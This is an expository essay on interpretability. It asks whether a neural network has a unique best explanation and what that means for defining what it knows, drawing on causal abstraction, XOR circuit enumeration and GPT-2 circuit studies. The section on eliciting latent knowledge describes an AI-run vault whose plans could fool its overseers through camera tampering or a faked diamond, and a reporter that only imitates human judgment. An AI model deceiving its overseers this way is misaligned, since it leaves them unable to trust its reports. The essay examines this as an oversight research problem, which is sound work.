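# Whether a neural network has one best explanation, and what that means for saying what it knows

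## What is an explanation of a neural network, and how could it define what the network knows?

A neural network is a mathematical function, often a very large one, that a computer evaluates in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them, applies a simple non-linear step and passes a new list to the next layer. The multipliers are called weights. A training procedure gradually adjusts them until the network does well on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and then they stay fixed. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with each input. Nobody sets the weights by hand or decides what each one should stand for, so even an engineer with a complete copy of the network, who can calculate its output for any input, may be unable to explain why it gives that output.

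Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks work. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a mathematical treatment of the subject, that in one sense there is nothing left to discover, because a network's weights and activations already account for every aspect of its outputs. But a reader learns nothing from them about the principles at work. A record of which output follows which input, on the other hand, leaves out the network's internal workings. Most explanations aim for a level between these two, which the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level. They describe the steps and intermediate quantities that lead from input to output.

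An explanation of a neural network has to account for a behavior, which is a pattern in the network's outputs over a stated set of inputs. For example, completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" is a behavior, provided one also states which rewordings of the prompt count. Researchers often explain a behavior by pointing to a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim produces it. They also speak of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as a sentence being in the past tense. A feature is typically spread over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other features.

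### Testing an explanation from the inside

Researchers test whether a circuit or feature does what someone claims by intervening, which means changing an internal value while the network runs and observing the effect. An ablation is an intervention that removes the value or replaces it with something uninformative, such as its average. Geiger and colleagues define interventions on causal models, which consist of variables, the values each may take, and a rule for each variable that sets its value from the others. Their smallest example has two variables: X is a digit from 0 to 9, and Y is true if X is greater than 5. When X is 0, Y is false. An intervention that sets Y to true replaces Y's rule with a constant, so Y no longer depends on X, and X stays at 0. In a larger model, only variables that depend on Y could change as a result.

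A network is a causal model in this sense, and so is a simple algorithm proposed as its explanation. The question is when the algorithm mirrors the network. For example, a toy network that adds three digits a, b and c might have two hidden units, u = 2a and v = 2b, and output (u + v)/2 + c. The proposed algorithm computes S = a + b, then outputs S + c. Comparing the two requires an alignment map, a function that assigns a value of S to each internal state of the network. Here the map is S = (u + v)/2.

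Give the network a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4. Then u is 2, v is 4 and the output is 7. Now replace u and v with the values they take when a is 3 and b is 2, namely 6 and 4, and leave c alone. The network's output becomes 9. There is another way to get there. Translate the new hidden values first, which gives S = 5, set S to 5 in the algorithm and let the algorithm run with c = 4. It also gives 9. One can run and then translate, or translate and then run, and arrive at the same place. Mathematicians draw this as a square of arrows and call it a commuting diagram. The condition in Geiger and colleagues, in slightly simplified notation, is

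τ(Solve(N, i)) = Solve(A, ω(i))

where N is the network, A the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. Solve stands for the values that all the variables settle on under the intervention, τ is the alignment map, and ω matches each intervention on the network with one on the algorithm. When the equation holds for every intervention in an agreed set, and the algorithm merges details of the network into fewer variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Merging of this kind is called coarse-graining. In the toy case u = 6 with v = 4 and u = 4 with v = 6 are different states of the network and the same state of the algorithm. How finely a description tells such states apart is its grain.

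Interventions matter because a network can match an algorithm's outputs without computing them the same way. Suppose a second network also computes u and v, but its output unit ignores them and adds a, b and c directly. On every ordinary input it agrees with the first network and with the algorithm, and S can be read off its hidden units exactly as before. But when u = 6 and v = 4 are swapped in, it still gives 7 while the algorithm gives 9, so the algorithm misdescribes how this network computes its output. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that its outputs match the network's, with or without interventions, so a claim of faithfulness means little until one knows which interventions it covers and how close the match is. One common score, interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), repeats the swap over many pairs of inputs and measures how often the network and the algorithm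 give the same output. The first toy network scores 100 percent.

Researchers can read and set every internal value in a neural network exactly, which they can't do in a brain or an economy. Geiger and colleagues therefore think that claims about a network's structure should face strict experimental tests.

### The diamond vault

Some people want explanations of networks so that they can find out what a network knows but does not reveal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault. The vault holds a diamond, and its sensors and machinery are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. At the system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the video from the vault's camera so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would show afterwards.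 The system searches through many action sequences, and people, or a model trained to copy their ratings, judge the predicted videos. The system then carries out a sequence whose video looks good.

People cannot follow the more elaborate action sequences, so they can judge them only by the video. A plan that keeps the diamond safe can produce the same video as one that lets a thief replace it with a convincing fake, or one that tampers with the camera, so all three get the same rating. More cameras would help for a while, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* expresses doubt that they would be enough against systems able to make very sophisticated plans. It also objects to having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the machine that guards it.

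The predictor seems to have the missing information. It correctly forecasts what the camera will show after a complicated series of events, even when one of them stops the camera from showing the room, and it is hard to see how it could do that if nothing in its computation reflected the tampering. In this sense, Christiano and colleagues write, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Getting such information out is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The obvious method is to add a second output, called a reporter, that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People could train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, but a reporter that only imitates what a person would conclude from the video would do as well on those cases as an honest one.

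*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to behave as they would under better supervision, still describes the problem using the same two reporters. It also cites research that found directions in a network's activations that can be used to recover information about what is true, without labeling the activations in advance. These results show that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The second toy network above illustrates how a network can contain information it doesn't use.

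Christiano and colleagues describe what an honest reporter would do by assuming, for simplicity, that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which, and that people reason with a different one. A person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The honest reporter goes through the points, finds the diamond and returns the matching human value. This function has the same form as the alignment map in the adding example, which someone simply wrote down. For a real predictor, Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot specify precisely what such functions should do, or even why one should expect them to exist.

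### What the authors claimed about knowledge

In their 2021 document, Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge, and they count it as an advantage of their approach that it lets them avoid "thorny philosophical questions about the nature of knowledge". They look for cases in which a proposed training strategy would produce a reporter that answers wrongly although, on any reasonable view, the model knows better. This only requires recognizing clear cases, such as someone stealing the diamond and leaving a fake in its place. They set aside unclear ones, such as the diamond's atoms being replaced one by one with other carbon atoms over many years.

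They do list features that make it a clear case of a model knowing the answer to a question. The question must concern something definite in the world, and the wrong answer must be very different from the right one. The thing in question must have observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model must understand how people talk about it. The thing must also matter to the model's score in training. The most demanding condition is that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the thing, and that this correlation is causally responsible for the good score. Finally, on the input at hand, the model's output must do much better than it would have if the wrong answer had been true, because of that same feature.

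A case that meets all of these is strong evidence against a training strategy. The authors do not present the list as necessary conditions, and they allow that someone might construct a case that meets every item even though the model still does not seem to know. Human judgment settles such disputes. They expect that research might one day reach the point where people argue over what a model really knows, which they would consider significant progress. This is a reasonable way to reject bad methods, but it would be much less useful for certifying that a good one had worked.

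Explanation comes up in an appendix section on reasons for consistency. People have many beliefs of the form "if the diamond is in the room after ten minutes, it is probably there after eleven". A predictor and reporter together have to reproduce these patterns, and an honest reporter and an imitating one would do so for different reasons. The honest reporter exposes a pattern already present in the predictor's internal structure, while the imitator searches for a story that a person would find consistent. Someone who could trace the reason for the consistency could tell the two reporters apart.

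The authors think of a reason roughly as a way of verifying that a pattern holds. The crudest reason is to run the whole computation on many inputs and check whether the pattern holds. In a lucky case, a much shorter reason would do. If one neuron stood for "diamond in the room at ten minutes", another for "diamond in the room at eleven", and a large weight connected them, then pointing to that weight would nearly be enough. They also suggest other views, for instance that a reason is a chain of local relationships that together account for a larger one. They call this probably their most exciting approach, and also "pretty vague".

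In 2022 Christiano took it further in an Alignment Research Center post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He starts with a set of situations in which nobody tampers with anything, and the predictor's outputs keep showing the diamond on camera. This pattern is very specific, involving millions of pixels, views from several cameras that agree with one another, and an object whose look and position hardly change. One can explain it by the predictor's history, since training shaped the predictor to match a world in which diamonds stay where they are. Christiano wants what he calls a mechanistic explanation, which ignores the history and shows how these particular weights, run on this distribution of inputs, produce the pattern.

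Two predictors can need different mechanistic explanations for the same regularity, such as the persistence of objects. A crude predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist. A detailed one might simulate light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms, so that persistence follows only indirectly from the physics. In the second case, Christiano expects only an explanation in some sense weaker than a proof.

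Suppose researchers have such an explanation, and call it the normal reason. When the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera for a new input, they can ask whether it does so for the normal reason. If a robber has swapped in a fake, it does not, because the image now stays the same as a result of someone copying it. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. Atoms ordinarily stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here someone caused an enormous disturbance and arranged for everything to look the same afterward. Christiano suggests that one could even define the diamond not having been stolen as its still appearing on camera for the normal reason.

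The suggestion concerns theft, and he adds that he doesn't care about the wording. A departure from the normal reason also doesn't amount to knowledge that the diamond is gone. If the original situations contained no attempted thefts, a clever new defense that does save the diamond may count as abnormal too. He also acknowledges a larger gap, which is that he did not yet have an adequate notion of explanation. He named two candidates, a form of heuristic argument that the center was developing and a method from Redwood Research called causal scrubbing.

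### The definition, and what it takes for granted

Put these ideas together and a way of defining knowledge suggests itself:

A network knows F when the best explanation of its predictions relies on F.

Neither document contains that sentence. It is a schema that can be filled in with different notions of explanation, and anyone who wants to turn the search for reasons into an account of knowledge would have to accept it. An explanation relies on F if it includes some internal quantity that stands for F and no longer accounts for the predictions without that part. In the vault, suppose the best explanation of a forecast relies on one quantity for the diamond's position, which has the value "outside", and another for the copy on the pedestal. Then the predictor knows that the diamond is gone, whatever any reporter answers. Suppose instead that the best explanation includes only a rule that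 pictures of pedestals tend not to change. Then the predictor does not know that the diamond is gone, though its forecast may be just as accurate.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies to language models an account of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies published in 1990. On this account, a system tacitly knows a rule when an internal structure corresponding to the rule causes its behavior, even though nobody wrote the rule into it. This requires less than explicit knowledge, where the system consults a rule stored in a database, and more than mere conformity, where the outputs only have to fit the rule. Conformity alone doesn't settle which rule a network knows. Budding's example is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its outputs fit a rule about pointy and floppy ears, and they may fit a rule about slitted and round pupils equally well.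 A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils could separate the two rules, but it still wouldn't show what happens inside the network.

As evidence that language models have more than conformity, Budding cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's internals so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. When asked about the walk to the tower, the edited model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate. A change that carries over to related questions suggests a structure with a real causal role, though Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Not everyone will call this "knowledge", since knowing the capital of France arguably requires some concept of France, and an internal structure might guide behavior without one. The same objection applies to the schema, but its defender can reply that the vault's owner needs to learn whether the diamond is there, whatever we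 call the state that carries the information.

A more serious difficulty is that "the best explanation" assumes there is only one. Looking inside a network was supposed to remove the ambiguity that Budding finds in outputs, but it will do so only if the internals support a single explanation. In their appendix on interpretability, Christiano and colleagues ask how evaluators should choose among many different interpretations of one model. They warn that where human concepts correspond to very complicated functions of the internals, a reporter can in effect make up the structure the evaluators are looking for. They add that fully defining the checks for choosing an interpretation would itself be a plausible solution to ELK. The Alignment Research Center post also grants that one explanation may have many separate parts. For example, a thousand heuristics might each contribute to the diamond's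 steady appearance. Christiano proposes a rule for working with these parts, which he calls sub-explanations.

Rival explanations are a bigger problem for the schema than a single explanation with a thousand parts. Suppose two accounts of the same predictor match its outputs and predict the effects of interventions equally well. One uses a quantity for where the diamond is. The other has no such quantity and instead uses what light reaches the camera. On the first account the predictor knows that the diamond is gone, and on the second it knows only what the picture will look like. Unless something makes one account the best, the vault's owner cannot use the schema to find out whether the predictor knows the diamond is gone.

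## How many explanations fit one small network?

The two accounts of the vault's predictor were imaginary, but very small networks supply real pairs like them. The usual example is exclusive-or, or XOR, an operation on two inputs that are each on or off. Its output is on when exactly one of the inputs is on. A network cannot compute XOR in a single step, so there is always something inside to explain, and there are several ways to assemble XOR from simpler operations. Two of them are:

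Algorithm A: (x or y) and not (x and y)

Algorithm B: (x and not y) or (y and not x)

With 1 for on and 0 for off, they work out as follows.

| x | y | A: x or y | A: x and y | B: x and not y | B: y and not x | Output of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs agree on every row, but the steps leading to them do not. Algorithm A works out whether both inputs are on and uses the answer to switch the output off. Algorithm B never works this out. When both inputs are on, its two intermediate values are 0 and 0, the same as when both are off, so nothing between B's inputs and its output tells the two cases apart. If a network runs A, one can say that it registers that both inputs are on. If it runs B, it registers only that one input is on without the other.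 (B also takes one more logic gate than A, if each "not" counts as a gate.)

One would expect a look at the network's internals to show which algorithm it runs. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about interpretability, presents a network simple enough to check by hand in which it doesn't. The network has three hidden units, h1, h2 and h3. Each unit adds up its inputs and returns almost exactly 1 if the total is above zero and almost exactly 0 if it is below. Calling that operation "step", the whole network is

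h1 = step(x − 1/2)

h2 = step(y − 1/2)

h3 = step(x + y − 3/2)

output = step(h1 + h2 − 2·h3 − 1/2)

h1 copies x, h2 copies y, and h3 is on only when both inputs are on. To find algorithm B, define p = h1 − h3, which is 1 exactly when x is on and y is off, and q = h2 − h3, which is 1 exactly when y is on and x is off. The output is step(p + q − 1/2), which is "p or q", so the network runs B. To find algorithm A, define r = h1 + h2 − h3, which is "x or y", and s = 1 − h3, which is "not both". The output is step(r + s − 3/2), which is "r and s", so the network runs A. Both formulas expand to step(h1 + h2 − 2·h3 − 1/2), so the arithmetic supports both readings equally.

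An obvious ablation doesn't distinguish the two readings either. If we turn both inputs on and force h3 to 0, the output comes on. On reading A, the network has lost the signal that both inputs are on, and "x or y" still holds. On reading B, p and q have both become 1, which no real input produces, and "p or q" is 1.

The post concludes that the existence of a true mechanism is subjective and depends on which features a person finds more useful to think with. The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Suppose an explanation has to give each intermediate value its own neurons. Then reading A survives, with "x or y" in h1 and h2 together and "both on" in h3. Reading B fails because its values, p and q, both depend on h3, so the three units can't be divided into two separate groups that each carry one value. The ambiguity in this network therefore depends on how freely people may choose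 the alignment map, and they can give reasons for stricter or looser limits.

### When two explanations conflict

The two readings describe different algorithms. Other pairs of explanations differ in less important ways, so counting all differences equally will exaggerate how much is in dispute.

Two researchers might both accept algorithm A but place "x or y" in different neurons. They would agree on what the network computes but disagree on which neuron to ablate to stop it. Or one might say only that the network computes XOR while the other lists the steps of A. These accounts differ in their level of detail, and both can be true, just as the adding network in the previous section can be correctly described in terms of u and v or in terms of their combination S. Two explanations might also differ only in labels, as when one calls a neuron "both on" and the other calls it "not both" and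 swaps 0 and 1 throughout. Or two explanations might seem to agree only because nobody has tested them on enough inputs. "The inputs differ" and "the inputs add up to an odd number" give the same answer for every combination of 0 and 1, but they conflict when the inputs are 0 and 2.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines two explanations as incompatible if they have the same explanatory goal and the same simplification strategy but propose different computational abstractions. A computational abstraction is an algorithm together with an account of where in the network it runs, so explanations can conflict by proposing different algorithms or by placing the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The goal here is to account for the outputs of one particular trained network, and the strategy is the method for finding and accepting explanations.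 Explanations of different behaviors or at different levels of detail do not conflict under this definition, and philosophers of science often accept such variety under the name of explanatory pluralism.

Two explanations may place the same computation in different neurons. Counting that as a conflict makes sense for someone who wants to edit the network, but it matters less to someone asking what the network knows, since the network registers "both on" whichever neuron computes it.

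Méloux and colleagues borrow the word "identifiable" from statistics, where a model's parameters are identifiable if only one set of values is compatible with the data under given assumptions. By analogy, a method of explanation is not identifiable if two incompatible explanations can meet its criteria equally well. Interpretability researchers rarely say they assume their explanations are unique, but their wording suggests they do. Méloux and colleagues list papers that refer to "the curve circuit" or to discovering "the circuit" for a task.

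### Trying every candidate

Large networks have too many possible explanations to check them all, so researchers use shortcuts that find one or a few. Researchers who find one circuit this way learn little about how many others would have passed the same tests. Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks so small that a computer could list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it on XOR with a little random noise added to the inputs, then applied the two most common strategies in interpretability research.

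The circuit-first strategy, which they call "where-then-what", looks for a part of the network that produces the behavior and then works out what that part computes. The test for a circuit is its error:

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give the same output)

They took every possible circuit, removed all neurons and connections outside it, and ran what was left as its own network. A circuit with an error of zero counted as perfect. For each perfect circuit, they looked for logic gates its neurons could be computing, starting from the inputs and working towards the output. At each neuron, the program took the 0s and 1s already assigned to the neurons feeding into it, ran the network on every combination, and looked for a cutoff that splits the resulting activations into a high group and a low group. Each workable cutoff turns the neuron into a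 gate. If no cutoff worked, the program abandoned that reading, and if several did, it followed each of them. A reading that reaches the output meets the commuting condition from the previous section, without the interventions. The program always labeled the high group 1 to avoid counting relabelings as separate readings.

The algorithm-first strategy, or "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. XOR has 56 formulas that use only "and", "or" and "not" with up to three levels of nesting. For a given formula, the program tried mapping its intermediate values to every possible group of neurons and tested each mapping by IIA, the swapping test from the previous section. The test runs the network on each of XOR's four inputs and copies in a value from each of the four, which makes 16 swaps per intermediate value. A mapping is perfect if it passes all of them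 for every intermediate value. Méloux and colleagues counted only minimal perfect mappings, which roughly means leaving out any mapping that a broader one already covers. Their score also assumes that different intermediate values are stored in different neurons, which rules out reading B in the three-unit network above.

### What the search found

In the main example, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. For the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tested only two formulas on this network, algorithms A and B. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm.

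The result for A and B matters more than the large totals because each intermediate value had its own neurons, and both algorithms still scored 100 percent on every swap. The criterion therefore supports two contradictory claims, that the network computes whether both inputs are on and that it computes XOR without computing that value.

They then trained many more networks to see whether the main example was unusual. Networks of the same size, trained on a single gate without noise, averaged 52.3 circuits and about 107,000 circuit readings. The algorithm-first search found far fewer explanations, averaging 2.7 algorithms and 9.9 mappings per network. The main example's 159 mappings are therefore far above average, though even the average is too many to give a single answer.

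Wider networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks for which a search found nothing. Fewer than 2 percent of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. One might have hoped that wider networks would have fewer explanations, since they need a smaller fraction of their neurons for the task and could leave the rest idle.

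Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer on one to six logic gates at once, with a separate output for each gate. They expected that training on more gates would leave fewer neurons for each one. The number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to four, then showed no clear change. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on small Boolean networks, also found that wider hidden layers lead to significantly more equivalent circuits, and that the simpler the task, the more redundant circuits a single causal pathway has. Training methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly related to uniqueness.

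Imperfect training does not explain the result either. Méloux and colleagues varied how closely the networks had to fit the gate before training stopped. The strictest settings modestly reduced the number of algorithms but did not change the number of mappings per algorithm. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of readings per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. They also found several explanations for untrained random networks that happened to compute a gate.

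### How much of this is real disagreement?

Most of the counts are lower bounds on how many explanations pass the tests. In the experiments beyond the main example, the circuit search skipped any circuit that kept 70 percent or more of the network, because there were too many to check. Larger circuits have far more readings, so the skipped ones would have added many. The reading search missed explanations that spread one gate over several neurons, and the 159 mappings come from only two of the 56 formulas.

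They are not lower bounds on the number of rival explanations, though. An appendix to the paper goes through another XOR network in detail, and the details show how the totals build up. This network has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 readings. The appendix prints all 24 readings of one circuit. The first reading is

not (not-both implies neither)

where "not-both" and "neither" are the gates that the circuit's first two neurons compute. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so the formula says that not both inputs are on and at least one is. That is algorithm A. The second reading is

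not ((not-both or neither) implies (not-both implies neither))

This longer formula is algorithm A with a redundant step, although it looks quite different. If neither input is on, then they are not both on, so "not-both or neither" means the same as "not-both".

All 24 readings have a "not-both" neuron and a "neither" neuron in the first layer, but the two neurons swap roles in half of them. The first neuron computes "not-both" with a cutoff just below zero and "neither" with a cutoff of 0.321, so its activation must be highest when no input is on, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. It effectively counts the inputs that are on, and a search that allows only two values per neuron has to split that count in one place or the other. An explanation with three values could cover both halves of the list, so much of the disagreement comes from how many values an explanation allows.

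The algorithm-first search on the same network gave a similar result. Four of the 56 formulas fit, with 12 mappings among them. One is algorithm A, in the form "not both, and at least one". Another is "not (both or neither)", which is the same formula with its intermediate values negated, and it uses the same neurons. Méloux and colleagues meant to exclude trivial variations such as negated gates, but their search still included this one. The other two are also A, with a redundant step. Algorithm B is not among the four, all of which compute whether both inputs are on. Anyone who asked whether this network registers that fact would get the same answer from all four formulas, despite the 12 mappings.

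The showcase network is different because B fits it too. Cases like this one are therefore the main evidence for serious non-uniqueness, and the totals of tens or hundreds of thousands are much weaker evidence. Méloux and colleagues say that most of the showcase's 45,543 circuit readings and 159 mappings are incompatible, but they count explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, and the appendix suggests that they also do so if the explanations differ only by redundant steps. Their overview diagram lists only 25 unique abstractions for the circuit-first search, which doesn't match 45,543 and may come from a stricter way of counting.

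The circuit test is also weak. A circuit passes if it would compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, which doesn't show that the full network uses it. Redundant networks contain parts that could each do the computation alone but normally share it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter requirements, such as a causal justification for leaving a component out of the explanation. *Comparing across possible worlds*, part of a blog series on similar networks, tried something close to that.

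*Comparing across possible worlds* tests circuits by running the network on two inputs and transplanting a circuit's internal values from one run into the other. Several circuits scored perfectly on two of the tests, which check whether the circuit's values are enough to restore the original output and whether replacing them destroys it. Two more tests check whether the rest of the network can restore the output by itself and whether disturbing the rest spoils it. One set of neurons scored highest on both, but the leading circuits within that set, which differed only in which connections they kept, all scored the same. The stricter causal tests therefore reduced the number of candidates but did not single out one circuit.

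### From toy networks to larger ones

Méloux and colleagues also tried one larger network, which they trained to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. It took images of 784 pixels and had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons before the output. Enumerating circuits in the whole network was impossible, so they cut it at the first of the three-neuron layers, ran the images through the front part, and used the results as data for the back part. The back part had 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the front part can continue into any of these, so if the front part has at least one valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209.

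The condition is easy to meet, because the whole front part reproduces itself perfectly. But the circuits this guarantees may all share that front part and differ only among the last few neurons, where the network is as small as the XOR examples. The search did not cover the two wide layers. The experiment shows that a small piece of a larger network can have the same problem, but it gives little evidence about how the larger part behaves.

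The other experiments leave the effect of scale open too. Large networks are wide, which increased the number of explanations in those experiments, and they do many things at once, which reduced it. Experiments with logic gates on a few neurons can't show which effect is stronger, or what happens with algorithms that involve more than on and off, or with inputs too varied to list. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to large language models, but reply that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why. Researchers have since looked for rival circuits in language models, with mixed results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found circuits that differ in structure but compute the same thing, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports rival circuits that are not functionally interchangeable.

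## Do language models have more than one circuit for the same task?

Language models are too large to list every possible circuit, as Méloux and colleagues did for smaller networks. To find alternative circuits, researchers have to repeat a search and steer it away from the circuits already found.

### How a search finds a circuit

Most of this research studies transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a block that works on each token's information separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and later components read that total. Leaving out some rescaling steps,

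final total = token embeddings + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs

where the embeddings are the lists of numbers that stand for the tokens.

The input to any component is therefore a sum, with one term for each earlier component. Each term is an edge in a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs. Deleting an edge removes one term from one component's input, while other components still receive that term. A circuit is a subset of the graph's edges. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this work uses, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and its graph has about 32,500 edges.

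The usual test case is a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues introduced this task, indirect object identification (IOI), in 2022 and worked out a circuit for it in GPT-2 small by hand. Later methods automate the search. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, deleting one edge at a time. If deleting an edge changes the model's next-token probabilities by less than a threshold, the edge stays out. Other methods give every edge a switch and train the switches while the network's weights stay fixed, rewarding correct answers and having few edges switched on.

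Researchers then run the network with only the selected edges and count how often it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". They also delete the circuit and keep everything else, which should ruin performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls these two tests faithfulness and completeness.

A deleted term has to be replaced with something. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average over many prompts. Resampling uses the component's value on another prompt, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names.

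### Two circuits that share 4 percent of their edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, started from DiscoGP, a method that trains switches and requires the circuit to work with every other edge set to zero. They call such a circuit a sheaf. Once they had one, they searched again with an extra penalty, so that training minimized

loss = task error + a × size + b × incompleteness + c × overlap

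where a, b and c are weights. The overlap term is

overlap = (1/E) × (sum of p over all edges in earlier circuits)

where E is the number of edges in the graph and p, between 0 and 1, says how far an edge's switch is currently open. Reusing an edge from an earlier circuit costs something, so the search will avoid it if other edges do as well.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289. Both chose the right name on every prompt. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, or 4.1 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice chance, but still very low. Without the penalty, two runs that differ only in their random starting point share 18.5 percent, and Chen and colleagues warn that people could mistake such a figure for stability.

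The same procedure gave pairs of circuits for grammar tasks and for a task in which the model completes the documentation of a Python function. These are some of the results for GPT-2 small:

| Task | Example | Accuracy of the two circuits | Shared edges | Shared components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "John bought flowers for" (Mary, not John) | 100% and 100% | 4.1% | 64.2% |
| Pronoun gender | "Margaret is describing" (herself, not himself) | 96.0% and 95.3% | 6.2% | 62.1% |
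| Noun number | "This woman sees these" (eyes, not eye) | 100% and 96.2% | 5.8% | 55.3% |
| Python documentation | the next variable name | 98.9% and 100% | 11.0% | 93.0% |

The last column shows that the two circuits in a pair mostly use the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently. A coarser search that selected whole components would make the two look much more alike, but we might also learn less about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five models and found that circuits made of whole components recur from one example to the next, but deleting one task's circuit harms an unrelated task about as much as deleting the unrelated task's own circuit does. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but changed from example to example.

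Low overlap also occurs with methods other than DiscoGP and in models other than GPT-2. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, 20 penalized searches on IOI found circuits with only 39 edges in common, though their average accuracy was 80 percent. ACDC returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it visited the heads within a layer. With resampling, 174 edges, about half the size of an average circuit, still appeared in every run. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task in five Pythia models. Two runs on different samples of the same kind of text shared 79 percent of their combined edges in the smallest model and 38 percent in the largest, although the circuits appeared to do the same computation.

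### Eleven edges that always come back

Chen and colleagues repeated the penalized search 20 times for each task. The 20 IOI circuits averaged 99.6 percent accuracy and used 7,382 different edges between them, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. Without the penalty, 20 edges were common to every circuit. They conclude that the searches are not converging on a common core.

However, 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, even though the search was penalized for reusing edges. An average circuit kept less than 3 percent of the network's edges, so 20 random selections of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. When Chen and colleagues ran the 11 edges alone, with everything else set to zero, the network still scored over 90 percent. These edges look a lot like a common core, surrounded by some 900 others that vary from run to run.

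They then searched within the 11 for the smallest circuit that still worked, and found one with three edges and an accuracy of 86.7 percent. It goes from the token embeddings to the first layer's MLP, then to one attention head near the end of the network, then to the output. The middle edge feeds only the part of the head that determines what it copies, not the part that determines which tokens it copies from, so the head cannot select a name by its role in the sentence. Presumably this circuit relies on the wrong name occurring twice and the right one once.

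Deleting the three edges from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52.3 percent, about what guessing would give. When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges from the search, they found no circuit above 80 percent. In IOI prompts, the person who acts in the second clause is sometimes the first name in the sentence, as in the John and Mary example, and sometimes the second. But when they searched using prompts of each order separately, with the three edges still banned, they found circuits that performed well and used less than 3.5 percent of the network's edges.

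They take this as evidence that no edge is essential to the task. Another reading is that IOI is two tasks under one name, and that a single small circuit needs the three edges to handle both. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) supports that reading, because circuits found on one variant of a task often failed on another. For IOI, all three models in the study had pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts.

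Chen and colleagues also deleted the three edges from the otherwise complete network. Accuracy stayed at 99.8 percent or higher when they deleted any one edge, but fell to about 31 percent, well below chance, when they deleted any two. If the edges mattered only as a chain, deleting one would break the chain and deleting a second would change nothing, so they must also matter through other routes.

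### A theorem about why circuits multiply

Chen and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, based on counting. Suppose each edge contributes a fixed list of numbers, its effect on the model's answer scores for every test prompt, and a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' lists. Divide the range of possible sums into cells of width δ. For circuits of s edges, the number of cells is at most about

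K = (2sB/δ + 1)^D

where B is the largest effect any edge has on one score and D is the total number of scores, which is the number of prompts times the scores recorded for each. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must land in the same cell and so have nearly the same effect. If there are enough more, two of them must also share few edges.

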